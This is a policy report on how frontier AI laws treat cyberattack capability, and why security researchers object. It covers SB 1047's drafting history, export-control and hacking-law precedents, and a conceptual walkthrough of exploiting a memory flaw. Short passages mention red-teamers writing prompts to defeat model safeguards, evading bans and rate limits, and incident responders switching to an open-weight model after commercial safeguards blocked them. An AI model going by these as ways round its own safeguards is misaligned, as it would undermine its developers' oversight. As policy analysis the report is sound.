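# Security researchers' objections to cyberattack provisions in frontier AI laws, 2024 to 2026

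## What cyber capability triggers are and why security researchers care about them

Since 2024, lawmakers in the United States and officials in the European Union have drawn up rules for frontier developers, the companies that train AI models above a legal threshold of computing power. These companies have to assess and guard against dangers including cyberattacks and help with biological weapons. A cyber capability trigger is a provision that makes a developer's duties depend on whether its model could carry out or help with a cyberattack.

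Some security researchers object to these provisions. They look for flaws in software before criminals or spies find them, using the same skills as the attackers. The disclose.io project, which presses organisations to publish policies for receiving reports of flaws, explained the worry in *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026). A developer with a documented duty to reduce the risk of cyberattack has one more reason to refuse an ambiguous request that looks like hacking, even when the person asking has permission to test the system.

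Most of the argument has turned on four instruments:

- SB 1047, California: the legislature passed it in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September.
- The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, European Union: the European Commission published the final text on 10 July 2025.
- SB 53, California: Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.
- The RAISE Act, New York: Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

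SB 1047 was the stricter of the two California bills, as the law firm Goodwin noted in *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

### One flaw, from discovery to patch

Vulnerability research means looking for flaws in software or systems, usually so that someone can fix them. Suppose a program on an office server opens pictures that visitors upload. Each file begins with a number giving the picture's size, and the program sets aside that much memory without checking whether the rest of the file fits. A researcher installs the program on her own laptop and feeds it thousands of malformed files until one makes it crash.

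A crash may mean little, so she traces the cause. The file is labelled as a small picture but contains a large one, and the excess data overwrites neighbouring memory, including the record of which instruction the program should run next. She then builds a file that uses this flaw to open the laptop's calculator. Opening the calculator is harmless, but it shows that anyone who can upload a picture can run commands on the server. Security people call this demonstration a proof of concept. She sends it to the software's maker, whose programmers reproduce the fault, add the missing check and confirm that the file no longer works. Administrators then install the corrected version, called the patch, sometimes weeks later.

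An attacker who wanted to get into that server would do nearly all of the same work, including the calculator. The work first differs after the proof of concept runs, when the researcher reports it, while an attacker would keep it, replace the calculator with code that steals files, and use it on someone else's machine. The attacker can also compare the software before and after the patch to locate the flaw, then attack anyone who has not updated. People call work that can serve both sides in this way "dual use".

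Companies that invite outside testing set their limit at about the same step. Anthropic's disclosure policy, quoted in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* (2026), allows researchers only the actions "minimally required to reasonably prove" that a flaw exists and prohibits copying data out or deleting it.

That line disappears in a penetration test, an attack on a system with its owner's permission. A client hires a testing firm and signs a scope, a document listing the machines, dates and methods it allows. Within that scope, the testers may run the exploit on the live server, collect passwords and work their way from there to the payroll database. They take the same steps as in a break-in, and only the client's authorisation makes them lawful. That authorisation is in the contract, so someone who saw only the testers' commands would not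 find it.

Bug bounties extend a narrower permission to strangers. A company, such as OpenAI, publishes rules and pays for reports of flaws in its products. Many companies hire a platform to run their bounties. HackerOne, one such platform, asks clients in its *Safe Harbor* guidance to declare in advance that they regard good-faith security research as authorised and will not take legal action over it. Good-faith security research is, roughly, testing to find and report flaws in a way meant to avoid harm.

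Incident response begins after an attack has succeeded. Responders work out how the intruder got in, what the malicious code does and which other machines have the same vulnerability, so they routinely handle real exploits. When Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, investigated an intrusion in July 2026, commercial AI providers' safeguards blocked its responders' first attempts at analysis. They used an open-weight model instead, which they could run on their own machines without a provider's controls, according to disclose.io.

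### Capability, harm and incident

Rules on AI and cyberattack attach duties to three different things, and one law may use all of them. A capability trigger depends on what a model could do. For example, SB 53 requires developers to disclose how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). To do that for cyberattack, a developer has to find out how well its model can hack.

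A harm trigger covers a risk only if it could cause enough damage to reach the harm threshold, which is a set number of deaths or injuries or a sum of money. In SB 53 and similar state laws, the threshold is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. An incident trigger depends on an event that has already happened and that the developer must report. California's Office of Emergency Services must run the reporting system for critical safety incidents, which also accepts reports from the public, according to a summary in the policy database AGORA, *California SB 53* (2025).

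Any force the researchers' objection has comes from the gap between the catastrophes the law targets and the everyday hacking skills developers test for. Ordinary penetration tests do not kill fifty people or cause a billion dollars in damage, so they fall below the harm threshold, and disclose.io concedes that ordinary vulnerability research is not a covered catastrophic risk in any of the bills it examined. But a developer has to learn whether its model could support a catastrophic attack before one happens. It therefore tests for the skills such an attack would need, including finding flaws, writing working exploits and moving through a practice network. Penetration testers use these same skills in their daily work.

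None of the duties falls on researchers. In *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*, MultiState, a company that tracks state legislation, described SB 1047, the RAISE Act and the 2025 draft of SB 53 as applying only to large frontier developers. In August 2026, disclose.io read ten bills from seven states and found none that created an offence for researchers or made them liable for anything. It also found no safe harbour (a clause protecting stated conduct from liability or restriction) for authorised testing that uses a frontier model.

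Any effect on research therefore comes through a developer's decision about what its model will do and for whom. A chilling effect, in which people give up or refuse lawful work because they fear legal trouble, could occur among developers rather than researchers. Disclose.io labels this an inference. No statute it covers orders a company to filter requests, and the large developers were already refusing some offensive cyber requests before legislators drafted the bills.

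### What American law already protects

Security researchers had legal worries long before anyone regulated AI models. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, makes it a crime to access a computer "without authorization", and plenty of useful research begins without the owner's permission. In May 2022 the Justice Department revised its *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act* policy, under which a prosecutor "should decline prosecution" if the evidence shows that the defendant was doing, and meant to do, good-faith security research.

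The policy defines such research as accessing a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm, and using the results mainly to make that class of device or service safer. Looking for flaws in order to extort the owner does not qualify. The definition does not require the owner's consent, which makes the policy valuable to people who test without permission. The policy also rules out charging someone with exceeding authorised access merely for breaking the terms of service of a public website.

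But the document is guidance, and under its last paragraph it creates no right that a defendant could enforce in court. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, pointed out in *DOJ's New CFAA Policy is a Good Start* (2022) that companies can still sue researchers under the same act and that the policy does not affect state anti-hacking laws, some of which are broader. *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy to Provide Clarity for Cybersecurity Research*, a legal commentary on the site Mondaq, questioned how much the revision would change what prosecutors do.

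Copyright law is the other source of both legal protection and legal risk for researchers. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998 forbids bypassing the technical locks that control access to copyrighted works. Software is copyrighted, so a researcher who defeats the encryption on a home router to read its code could face a claim even if she never shares a copy. Casey Ellis, who founded the bug bounty company Bugcrowd, told Security Magazine that companies have often used the law to "clap-back at security researchers", with a chilling effect on their work.

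Every three years the Librarian of Congress adopts temporary exemptions from the ban, and one of them covers good-faith security research. The current text, in the Federal Register (2024), is stricter about permission than the Justice Department's policy. Researchers must either work on a device they have lawfully acquired or have authorisation from the system's owner or operator. Qualifying for the exemption is not a defence under other laws, and the text lists the CFAA among them. The exemption also doesn't cover toolmakers. GitHub, the code-hosting company, noted in *The Copyright Office expands your security research rights* (2021) that distributing tools that break the locks remains illegal even where using them is exempt.

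The exemption is up for renewal. In August 2026, Michael Specter, a computer scientist at the Georgia Institute of Technology who tests voting machines, smartphones and household devices, asked the Copyright Office to keep it. He argued in *Petition to Renew a Current Exemption Under 17 U.S.C. § 1201* (2026) that researchers still receive legal threats and that the exemption helps to stop those threats from deterring them. On 28 October 2026 the office announced that the Register of Copyrights, who advises the Librarian of Congress, intends to recommend renewing every existing exemption for which it had a petition except the one for repairing medical devices, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*. The security research exemption is therefore on course to be renewed from October 2027 to October 2030, though the Librarian has yet to adopt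 the rule.

### Research on AI and research with AI

Much recent advocacy for "AI research" concerns people who test AI systems, for example by trying to make a chatbot leak private data, give biased answers or ignore its safety rules. A penetration tester who asks a chatbot to read a client's source code or sort scan results is using the model as a tool to test a system that usually belongs to a third party. The same organisations often speak for both groups, so it is easy to assume that a protection for testing AI models also covers using them to test other systems.

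HackerOne's campaign shows how the confusion can arise. In *Regulatory Reform on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a letter to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, the company asked for federal protection for good-faith AI research. It complained that the Justice Department's policy covers traditional security flaws, while people who test AI also look for toxic content and other failures that are not security flaws. In January 2026, HackerOne released a model safe harbour for such testing. Companies that adopt it promise not to take legal action against researchers who examine their AI systems in good faith, and to support those researchers if third parties bring claims.

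The Copyright Office had considered the same group in 2024, when researchers asked for an exemption to study harmful outputs from generative AI. It refused the exemption but gave them part of what they wanted. As the Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law explained in *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*, the office concluded that writing prompts to defeat a model's safeguards, opening a new account after a ban and evading rate limits do not in themselves violate section 1201. The Register of Copyrights explained in the Federal Register that the researchers' difficulties came from the platforms' control over their own services, which an exemption would not change.

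That reasoning applies more strongly to research with AI. A penetration tester with a signed scope already has the client's permission and little to fear from the CFAA. She needs the model to respond to her requests, and neither the charging policy nor the copyright exemption entitles her to that. HackerOne's AI safe harbour does not help her either, because a developer that promises not to sue people who probe its model has not agreed to let them use it on somebody else's network.

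### Who the security community is

The security community includes several groups that want somewhat different things. Independent researchers work alone or in small teams, often uninvited, and care most about legal protection. They also have the most to lose from verified access, in which a provider gives fuller cyber capability only to users it has vetted, because they may have no employer to vouch for them. Vetting is easier for testing firms, which have contracts and company records to show. Security vendors, which sell protective software and services, can also manage vetting and might even benefit if it kept smaller rivals out. Corporate defenders, such as the staff who guard a bank's or a hospital's network, need capable tools but are also harmed when attackers have the same ones, so they may welcome restrictions that independent researchers resent.

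Much of the organised lobbying goes through bug bounty platforms, which act as intermediaries between researchers and the companies under test. The Hacking Policy Council, which advocates more favourable legal conditions for penetration testing, bug bounties and vulnerability disclosure, counts among its advisers Ellis, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer Ilona Cohen, and Brian Gorenc of the security vendor Trend Micro. HackerOne also sells tests of AI systems and names Anthropic, a frontier developer, among its customers. It may have a good case for protecting people who test AI, but that case also promotes a service it sells, and its commercial position is very different from that of a researcher whose account a provider has restricted.

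## Earlier disputes over rules on hacking tools, 2013 to early 2024

The objection to cyber capability triggers repeats an argument that began with export controls. The members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, 41 states in 2015, agree on lists of weapons and dual-use goods and control exports of those goods under their own laws. In December 2013 they added items connected with "intrusion software" to the lists.

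### What the 2013 definition covered

The drafters had surveillance companies in mind. The legal commentary site Just Security gives the example of FinFisher, a product marketed to secret police agencies as a way to install spyware through weaknesses in software updates.

To count as intrusion software, software had to be specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools or to defeat a device's protective countermeasures. It also had to extract or alter data, or change "the standard execution path of a program" so that outside instructions could run. A note to the definition excluded debuggers and a few other common tools.

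The researcher's picture file that opens a calculator meets the second part because it makes a program run instructions from outside. It also meets the first part if it has to get past the operating system's built-in protections, as working exploits now usually do.

The member states controlled systems, equipment and software for generating, operating, delivering or communicating with intrusion software, but not intrusion software itself. They also controlled the "technology" for developing intrusion software, a term that in export law includes technical know-how. They apparently wanted to let researchers keep exchanging exploits and malware samples while restricting the platforms that surveillance companies sell.

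Sergey Bratus, a computer scientist at Dartmouth College, thought the two-step structure would fail. Bratus, Capelis and colleagues (2014) argued in *Why Wassenaar Arrangement's Definitions of Intrusion Software and Controlled Items* that researchers now need to share tools as well as samples. The controlled list included these tools, which automate the search for flaws and the writing of exploits, partly so that researchers can work out which flaws are dangerous enough to fix first.

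They also argued that the definition equated a technique with one of its uses. Their main example was Detours, a Microsoft library that intercepts running programs and changes their behavior, which engineers use for monitoring, debugging and emergency patching. This example is debatable, because a general-purpose library may not count as "specially designed" to escape detection or defeat protections. The argument is stronger for exploits. As Bratus told Engadget in *Weaponizing code* (2015), "Exploits are proofs of vulnerabilities", and a researcher without one cannot show that the flaw exists.

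The group proposed controlling "exfiltration software" instead, roughly meaning software designed to send out data that it did not create, without informed permission from the data's creator or a user or administrator of the system. This would have covered spyware, which has to send data back to its operator, but not a proof of concept that only opens a calculator. People would have had to give permission through an interface that stated what would be accessed and who would receive it. Penetration testers get permission through a signed scope document, so a tool that copied a client's files during an authorised test might still have been controlled.

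Bratus (2015) returned to the problem a year later in *The Wassenaar Arrangement's intent fallacy*. He argued that judging a technology by what it can do fails for software, though he granted that the approach is appealing because it spares regulators the difficult task of judging intent.

### The American proposal of 2015

Wassenaar's lists take effect through national rules. On 20 May 2015 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department's export control agency, published its version, *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation*. Exporters would need a licence to send the listed items anywhere but Canada, with almost no exceptions outside government business. The agency said the controls would cover penetration testing products that use intrusion software, and "proprietary research on the vulnerabilities and exploitation of computers".

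An applicant would have to explain the item's technical capabilities and hand over parts of the source code if the agency asked. The agency promised favourable review for some buyers, including many American subsidiaries abroad, and expected to issue broad licences. But by default it would refuse a licence for anything that had or supported "rootkit or zero-day exploit capabilities". A rootkit hides an intruder's presence, and a zero-day is a flaw with no patch yet. Every flaw is a zero-day when a researcher first finds it, so the default refusal would have covered tools for exploiting newly found flaws.

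The controls could have had perverse effects on ordinary disclosure. American export rules do not cover published information, so a researcher could have posted an exploit publicly without a licence. She might have needed one, however, to send the same technical details privately to a foreign software maker so that it could prepare a patch before attackers learned of the flaw.

The agency did ask whether the rule would harm "legitimate vulnerability research, audits, testing or screening", and conceded that it did not know what the impact would be. Almost 300 comments arrived. In a later summary, Bureau of Industry and Security's *Information Security Controls* (2021), the agency grouped the complaints under three heads:

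- The entries were too broad and did not accurately describe the items that regulators wanted to control.
- The licensing burden would fall on legitimate transactions that improve security.
- The control on technology for developing intrusion software "could cripple legitimate cybersecurity research".

Bratus (2015), one of those who submitted comments, expected the rule to affect his own research directly and found it still too broad and vague after the agency published answers to common questions. Not all critics wanted the government to abandon controls. In joint comments, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) (2015) accepted the human rights case for controlling surveillance products and argued that the department could write a narrow rule without harming research and testing tools.

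Much of this was prediction, but licensing rules had already disrupted one hacking contest, Pwn2Own. The Zero Day Initiative (ZDI), which buys reports of flaws and passes them to software makers, ran the contest. According to eWeek's *Tech Allies Lobby to Keep U.S. Rule From Fettering Security Research*, ZDI withdrew it from the PacSecWest conference that November, citing the complexity of getting licences in Wassenaar countries. The American rule was still only a proposal, so ZDI's difficulty came from how other members applied the 2013 text. Mark Kuhr of the testing company Synack told eWeek that the international definition was narrower than the American draft but still exposed penetration testing tools to the cost and delay of licensing.

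### The carve-outs of 2017 and 2021

The United States did not adopt its draft. It renegotiated the agreement's text with the other member states in 2016 and 2017, and they published the changes in December 2017. They narrowed the entries on hardware and software to refer to "command and control" of intrusion software, and excluded products limited to basic software updates. The main gain for researchers was a note that exempted technology exchanged for vulnerability disclosure or cyber incident response.

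With these changes, the negotiators kept the definition that Bratus had criticized, which was based on what software does, but exempted certain purposes from the controls.

The American rule followed in October 2021 and, after a delay, took effect on 7 March 2022, according to *Export Controls on Cybersecurity Items Revised*, by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. It included a licence exception, Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE), which lets companies send the controlled items to most destinations without applying for a licence.

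The Bureau of Industry and Security expected the rule to have minimal effect, but its figures provide little evidence about the effect on research. In 2020, exporters made 980 shipments in the existing categories that the rule affected, and 120 of them went to countries where the new exception would generally not apply. The agency had no comparable records for the new categories covering intrusion tools.

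*Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE)*, as it appeared in the eCFR, the government's online text, in August 2026, excludes destinations in the country groups for embargoes and state sponsors of terrorism. The exception is also generally unavailable for private recipients in certain other countries, including those under American arms embargoes, but exporters may still use it for vulnerability disclosure and incident response. They may also send most of the intrusion-related items to banks, insurers, hospitals and subsidiaries of American companies in those countries.

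ACE is more restrictive for government recipients in a wider group of countries. Law360's *Applying Commerce Dept.'s New Cybersecurity Export Rule* (2022) pointed out that ACE has no general exclusion for disclosure and incident response when the recipient is one of these governments. The separate note agreed in 2017 applies to every kind of recipient, but it covers only technology. A researcher could therefore explain a flaw to such a government's security team without a licence and still need one to send a controlled software tool. ACE has a narrow allowance for national response teams in Cyprus, Israel and Taiwan.

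Penetration testing has no specific carve-out, so a company exporting a testing product relies on ACE's general permission. The exception is unavailable if the exporter knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the item to affect information or systems "without authorization by the owner, operator, or administrator". The same product can therefore qualify when the buyer plans an authorised test, but not when the exporter knows that the buyer plans a break-in. Regulators put this authorisation condition in the licence exception rather than in the definition of the controlled tools.

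### Georgia's unauthorised access bill

Georgia's 2018 bill SB 315 covered the act of getting into a computer. In 2017, an independent researcher reported a vulnerability at Kennesaw State University's election centre, and the FBI investigated and cleared him. The state attorney general's office responded by requesting the bill, according to Flanagan (2018) in *Why We Believe Georgia’s S.B. 315 Bill Will Increase Cybersecurity Risk*, a post for the security company Tripwire.

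Georgia law already punished people who entered a computer without authority in order to tamper with data, interfere with its use or make it malfunction. SB 315 required no such purpose. SecurityWeek's *New Bill in Georgia Could Criminalize Security Research* quoted the bill's text, which made it an offence to intentionally access a computer or network "with knowledge that such access is without authority". The penalty was up to a year in jail, a fine of up to $5,000, or both.

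Georgia Attorney General Chris Carr had a reasonable case for closing a gap in state law. In his office's *Carr Applauds Passage of Georgia Cybersecurity Bill* (2018), he described Georgia as one of only three states where a person could lawfully access someone else's computer if they disrupted, altered or stole nothing. The bill passed the Senate 42 to 7 and the House 107 to 63.

Opponents won one concession. EFF (2018) had warned the Senate that the Georgia bill's broad definition of "without authority" would make it a crime to breach a website's terms of service, and legislators exempted such breaches, but not good-faith security research. Tripwire asked Governor Nathan Deal to veto the bill and argued that the law needed an explicit exception for people acting in good faith to protect a business or its customers. In a separate letter the same day, EFF (2018) and a group of security specialists,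 academics and business owners warned that the bill would chill research and leave flaws in important systems undiscovered.

They also objected to an exemption for "active defense measures", steps a company takes against someone it believes is attacking it. The bill would have protected a company that struck back at a suspected intruder, possibly harming others, but it gave no specific protection to a researcher who found and reported an unsecured system.

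Some of the warnings about Georgia's cybersecurity bill were overstated. SecurityWeek relayed predictions that security companies and skilled researchers would leave for friendlier states, but most other states already had a comparable offence. Privacy World's *Cybersecurity Bill Vetoed in Georgia* (2018) judged the bill's approach to be similar to theirs. The objection to criminalising harmless access was sound, but it also applied to much of the rest of the country.

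Georgia Governor Deal vetoed the computer crime bill on 8 May 2018. Nadler (2018), in *Georgia governor vetoes cybercrime legislation*, reported that the veto followed a backlash from the state's cybersecurity industry. Deal wrote that the bill might "inadvertently hinder the ability of government and private industries" to protect themselves against breaches, and mentioned national security concerns, according to the message quoted in EFF's *Victory! Georgia Governor Vetoes Short-Sighted Computer Crime Law* (2018). He called for more discussion but did not endorse a right to test systems uninvited.

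### Executive Order 14110 and the comments to NIST

President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 raised the question for AI models. It defined a "dual-use foundation model" as a large, general-purpose model that performed well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or that could easily be modified to do so. One example was a model that enabled powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards meant to stop users from using the dangerous capabilities.

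This was an early cyber capability trigger, mainly for reporting requirements. Developers had to send the federal government the results of their tests, including any discovery of software vulnerabilities and development of exploits. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Harley Geiger, who works with the Hacking Policy Council, and Tanvi Chopra described the reporting duty in the Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *AI Hacking in the White House's Executive Order* without objecting to it. They were concerned about the term "red teaming". In security, it usually means imitating an attacker to test an organisation's defences, but the order used it for almost any structured search for flaws in an AI system, including discriminatory answers. They wanted agencies to extend the legal protections for good-faith security research to people who try to make models break their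 own rules, a practice they called guardrail hacking.

The Hacking Policy Council also focused on "AI testing and red teaming" in comments it filed on 2 February 2024 with the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST, the federal agency responsible for writing guidelines on red teaming, had asked the public for advice. The council described testing as a safeguard against poor security, discrimination, bias and inaccuracy in AI systems. It urged NIST to treat testing as only one part of a security programme, alongside risk assessment, vulnerability management and incident response planning. Mitchell (2024), in *Security group weighs in on testing, red-teaming aspects of NIST role*, reported that the council also stressed the distinction between security tests and other tests of AI.

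The comments were therefore about testing AI, and they are not evidence of an objection to the order's cyber capability trigger. Their stated focus did not include companies using a model to probe a client's network.

HackerOne, a company with close ties to the council, submitted a filing on the same date with the same emphasis. Ilona Cohen, one of the council's advisers, signed the filing, *RFI Related to NIST’s Assignments Under the Artificial Intelligence Executive Order* (2024). HackerOne asked for a technical guide to the different kinds of AI test, with their purposes, methods and measures of success. It also asked NIST to recommend procedures for receiving reports of AI flaws unrelated to security, along with "bias bounties", which pay people to find unfair or discriminatory behaviour. HackerOne, which had run such a bounty for Twitter in 2021, wanted existing liability protections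 to cover that work too.

HackerOne did not discuss the order's treatment of models that can hack, although it could have. NIST had asked about particular sections of the order, which did not include the definition of a dual-use foundation model or the reporting duty. But one of those sections called for guidance on evaluating AI capabilities that could cause harm, including in cybersecurity. NIST's later draft guidance on misuse of dual-use foundation models, produced under the order, dealt more directly with what developers should prevent.

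### How far the precedents carry over

The earlier rules put researchers and exporters themselves at legal risk. Under SB 315, a researcher could have gone to jail for looking at a badly protected server. Under the 2015 export proposal, she or her employer might have needed a licence to share unpublished details of an exploit with a colleague abroad. Frontier AI laws bind only developers, so their critics cannot cite a researcher who would face jail or need a licence under them.

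Bratus's point about capability also applies to AI models, since a model's ability to write an exploit is no better evidence of the user's purpose than the exploit itself. But an overbroad definition does less harm when it requires a developer to run tests and write up the results. Under the export proposal, a company would have needed a licence to send a tool for generating or delivering intrusion software to almost any country except Canada. A rule triggered by a model's capabilities would restrict research to a similar degree only if the developer responded by refusing researchers' requests.

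Pwn2Own is the nearest precedent for that indirect harm. The organiser withdrew because it found the licensing rules too troublesome, and the contestants lost a lawful event. But ZDI cited a specific legal obstacle, the need for licences, and a developer under a frontier AI law needs no licence to answer a penetration tester. Anyone who blames the law for a refusal therefore has to show that the developer would have answered without it.

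Wassenaar's carve-out for vulnerability disclosure exempted people from a control on what they could send, and Tripwire's proposed exception would have protected them from prosecution. Copying either clause into a frontier AI law would achieve little, because those laws place no duties on researchers. A useful clause would have to specify that developers can help with authorised testing without breaching their own duties.

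ACE's authorisation condition comes closer, because it applies to suppliers and depends on what they know about the customer's plans. But an exporter of testing products usually has an identifiable buyer and time to ask questions. An AI provider may know little about the user who asks it to exploit a server, and any permission from that user's client may be in a contract the provider has never seen. A law that penalised only knowing assistance would let the provider answer most such requests, including those from attackers who did not disclose their plans, while a law that required proof of permission would make the provider check contracts.

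## California's SB 1047 in 2024: who objected and how the cyber wording changed

California's legislators faced the same drafting problem in 2024, when State Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco introduced SB 1047. The bill was meant to cover AI models larger than any then on the market, which later versions defined as models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to find out whether such a model could cause one of a few kinds of disaster, including a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, and guard against it.

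Between March and August, legislators rewrote the cyber provision twice. They narrowed the definition of how a model had to contribute to an attack for the damage to count under the bill, but kept the duty to test what the model could do. Trade associations, investors and AI researchers made most of the public arguments, and they said very little about penetration testing or vulnerability research.

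### March: "hazardous capability"

The March text relied on the term "hazardous capability". According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on 2 April, a model had this capability if someone could use it to enable a listed harm in a way that would be "significantly more difficult" without access to a covered model. The listed cyber harm was at least $500 million of damage through cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

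An ability counted even if it appeared only after outside experts had fine-tuned the model (trained it further on new data) or modified it in some other way. For example, a model might find flaws in code but be unable to turn them into working exploits. If specialists could teach it to do so with some extra training, the developer would have had to treat it as able to write exploits from the start.

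The comparison with a world without the model favoured the developer. Human experts, ordinary scanning software and smaller AI models can all find flaws, so a covered model that only matched them would not have made an attack much easier. But this helped developers of mediocre models more than developers of useful ones, because defenders want a model that finds flaws their existing tools miss, and such a model would also make attacks easier.

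A developer could avoid most of the duties by making a "positive safety determination". To make one, the developer had to reasonably exclude the possibility that the model had a hazardous capability or came close to one, allowing for a margin of safety and for later modifications. This would have been hard to do if the model was good at finding flaws. Without the determination, the developer could still train and release the model, but only with safeguards and only if no unreasonable risk of critical harm remained.

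The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced AI and supported the bill, asked Wiener to drop the $500 million minimum for cyberattacks because developers could hardly assess such a figure in preliminary tests. That reasoning is sound, since a test can show whether a model breaks into a practice network but not what a real attack would cost the victims. Legislators kept the minimum. Without it, the definition would have come much closer to the skills that security testers use in an ordinary job for a hospital or a water company.

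### June: "critical harm"

In June the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) proposed replacing "hazardous capability" with "critical harm" throughout. The committee wanted to simplify the bill, which had alternated between the two terms and defined one by reference to the other. The cyber harm now included mass casualties as well as $500 million of damage, from one incident or several related ones, and a model had to have "caused or enabled" it.

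A hidden skill that only experts could bring out therefore no longer automatically counted as hazardous. Developers still had to look for such skills, because their testing procedures had to cover the risks of "post-training modification", which included fine-tuning, giving the model tools or data, removing its safeguards and combining it with other software.

The committee also removed the test that compared a harm with what could have happened without the model. Under that test, it said, the maker of a robot that went on a stabbing spree might escape the bill by pointing out that anyone can pick up a knife. The committee replaced the test with a narrower exclusion for harm from information that was already publicly accessible.

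The June wording made the bill stricter for security tools in one respect. Under the March wording, a developer could have argued that a competent human would have found the same flaw with a little more effort. After June, that argument no longer helped if nobody had yet published the flaw. The word "enabled" also had no qualifier, so a model that supplied one flaw in a long chain of steps might have counted as enabling the whole attack.

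### August: "precise instructions"

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), passed the Assembly on 28 August and the Senate the next day. The casualties or damage now had to result from a model "conducting, or providing precise instructions for conducting," a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The model also had to have caused or "materially enabled" the harm.

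| | March | June | August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber harm | $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure | Mass casualties or $500 million of damage from such attacks | Mass casualties or $500 million of damage from such attacks |
| The model's part | Someone could use it to enable the harm, if necessary after expert modification | It causes or enables the harm | It conducts the attack or gives precise instructions for it |
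| Main exclusions | Harm that would not be significantly more difficult to cause without a covered model | Harm from publicly accessible information | Harm from information an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere; harm from combined software to which the model did not materially contribute |

In the earlier example of the server that accepts uploaded pictures, a model that identifies the missing size check has found a flaw but has not given precise instructions for attacking a power company. A model that writes the file that opens the calculator comes closer, since an attacker could adapt the file, but it is doubtful whether the file would count as instructions for attacking a particular kind of target that the user never mentioned. A model that breaks into the power company's server by itself is clearly conducting the attack. The August wording therefore excluded most flaw-finding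 but still covered cases where a model runs the exploit itself.

The bill defined "critical infrastructure" and "advanced persistent threat" but not "cyberattack", so it was unclear whether the word covered a penetration test ordered by a system's owner. A court would probably have ruled that it did not, because an attack normally implies hostility. The question would rarely have mattered after an incident, because few incidents would have met the bill's high harm threshold. It would have mattered more when developers were deciding which abilities to test for and restrict.

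A developer could not have relied on the cyber wording alone, because other parts of the definition could also have covered a cyberattack. One part applied if a model acting with limited human oversight caused mass casualties or $500 million of damage, and its conduct would have been a crime if a human had done it with intent, recklessness or gross negligence. An autonomous hacking agent could have met that description regardless of its target. SB 53 adapted the oversight wording a year later. A final catch-all covered other grave harms of comparable severity.

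### The duty to test before release

The developer's duties under the bill still depended on what the model could do. Before releasing a model, the developer had to assess whether it was "reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm". For cyberattacks, that meant measuring the model's hacking skills. The developer had to record the tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, take reasonable care to install safeguards and, from 2026, hire an independent auditor every year. The developer could not release the model if an unreasonable risk remained.

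If the tests had shown that a model could take over a simulated electricity network, the bill would have let the developer choose how to respond. The developer might have withheld the model, trained it to refuse such tasks, monitored its users or offered the full version only to vetted customers. Most of these options would have disadvantaged honest security testers in some way.

One clause could have pushed developers towards the same level of caution. A court deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care could consider whether its safety protocol was "inferior, comparable, or superior" to those of companies with comparably powerful models. After a disaster, a company that had helped penetration testers write exploits while its rivals refused would have had to explain why. This is an inference about incentives, but it is the most direct link between the bill's text and the refusals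 that security researchers worry about.

For a first violation of SB 1047, the attorney general could have sought a penalty of up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used in training, or $10 million for a model at the $100 million threshold. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* (2024) described the August amendments as allowing lawsuits only once critical harm was imminent or had occurred. But the penalty clause was broader, covering violations that caused bodily harm, harm to property or theft, with no $500 million minimum. A developer that had neglected its duties on catastrophic risk might therefore have paid a penalty after a hack that did much less damage.

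Legislators exempted uses "exclusively related to the training or reasonable evaluation" of the model from the release duties. This would have helped specialists whom a developer hired to attack its own model, but not a penetration tester who used the model on a client's network, because she would be evaluating the network rather than the model.

### Public information and combined software

Two exclusions in the final bill were relevant to security tools. The first covered harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find from sources other than a covered model. If a model explained a well-known flaw or repeated a technique from a beginner's textbook, its developer therefore did not have to count any resulting harm as a critical harm.

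The exclusion was less useful for specialist work. A conference talk on a new way to exploit memory errors is public, but an ordinary person might not be able to find or understand it. A newly discovered flaw is not public until someone discloses it, so the exclusion was least useful for the research that defenders value most. The exclusion also covered only information, so it would not apply if a model ran a published exploit against a hospital, because the harm would come from the model's actions.

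The Assembly committee had already called the June version of this exclusion "imperfect". It worried that advanced AI would in effect inherit websites' legal protections, and that information found online might have come from another advanced AI. Wiener promised to keep working on the wording. The August text addressed the second worry by requiring a source other than a covered model, and added a test of what an ordinary person could reasonably find.

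The second exclusion covered harm from products that combined a model with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to the product's ability to do harm. For example, it would apply if criminals misused a scanner that found flaws by its own methods and used a frontier model only to turn the results into a readable report. It would not apply if the model chose which flaws to exploit and wrote the code to do so, which is work many vendors would want a model for.

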